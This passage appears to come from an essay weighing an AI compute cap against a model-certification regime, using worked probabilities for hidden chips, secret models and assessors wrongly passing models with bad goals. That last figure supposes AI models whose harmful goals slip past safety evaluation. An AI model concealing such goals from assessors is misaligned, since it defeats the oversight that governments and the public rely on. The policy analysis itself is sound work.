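At first the cap is better. Then researchers find better training methods, and the chance of harm from models within the cap rises from 5% to 12%. The certificate is now better, although inspectors are as good at detecting breaches as before. Better inspectors could not restore the cap's advantage, because even if nobody breached the cap, the chance of harm would be 12%, compared with 9.7% under the certificate.

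The parties could tighten the cap until the chance of harm from permitted models was back to 5%. But a lower cap is easier to breach with a few hidden chips. If tightening it raised the chance of an undetected breach from 10% to 25%, the total chance of harm would be 11.3%, which is lower than if the cap were left alone but higher than with the certificate.

The comparison understates the risk under the certificate, because a state could also train a secret model and never submit it. If this has the same 10% chance of happening as a breach of the cap, and the same 30% chance of causing harm, the certificate's total rises to 11.7%. The original cap then does much better than the certificate, the tightened cap does slightly better, and the outdated cap still does worse.

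The 30% chance of a wrong pass is the least certain of these numbers. If it were 50%, the certificate's total would be 15.5% even without secret models, which is worse than the outdated cap. Researchers have no good way to tell whether the real figure is nearer 30% or 50%, because they would need to know which models had bad goals. Inspectors can at least measure how often they find chips that a cooperative government has hidden for practice.

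The example also leaves out the benefits lost under a cap, the safe models that assessors would wrongly reject, and the secrets each kind of inspection would expose. It treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although a burdensome treaty gives states more reason to cheat. And it weights all serious harms equally, so a large cyberattack counts as much as human extinction. A government that cared mainly about extinction would need separate numbers, and might rank the options differently.
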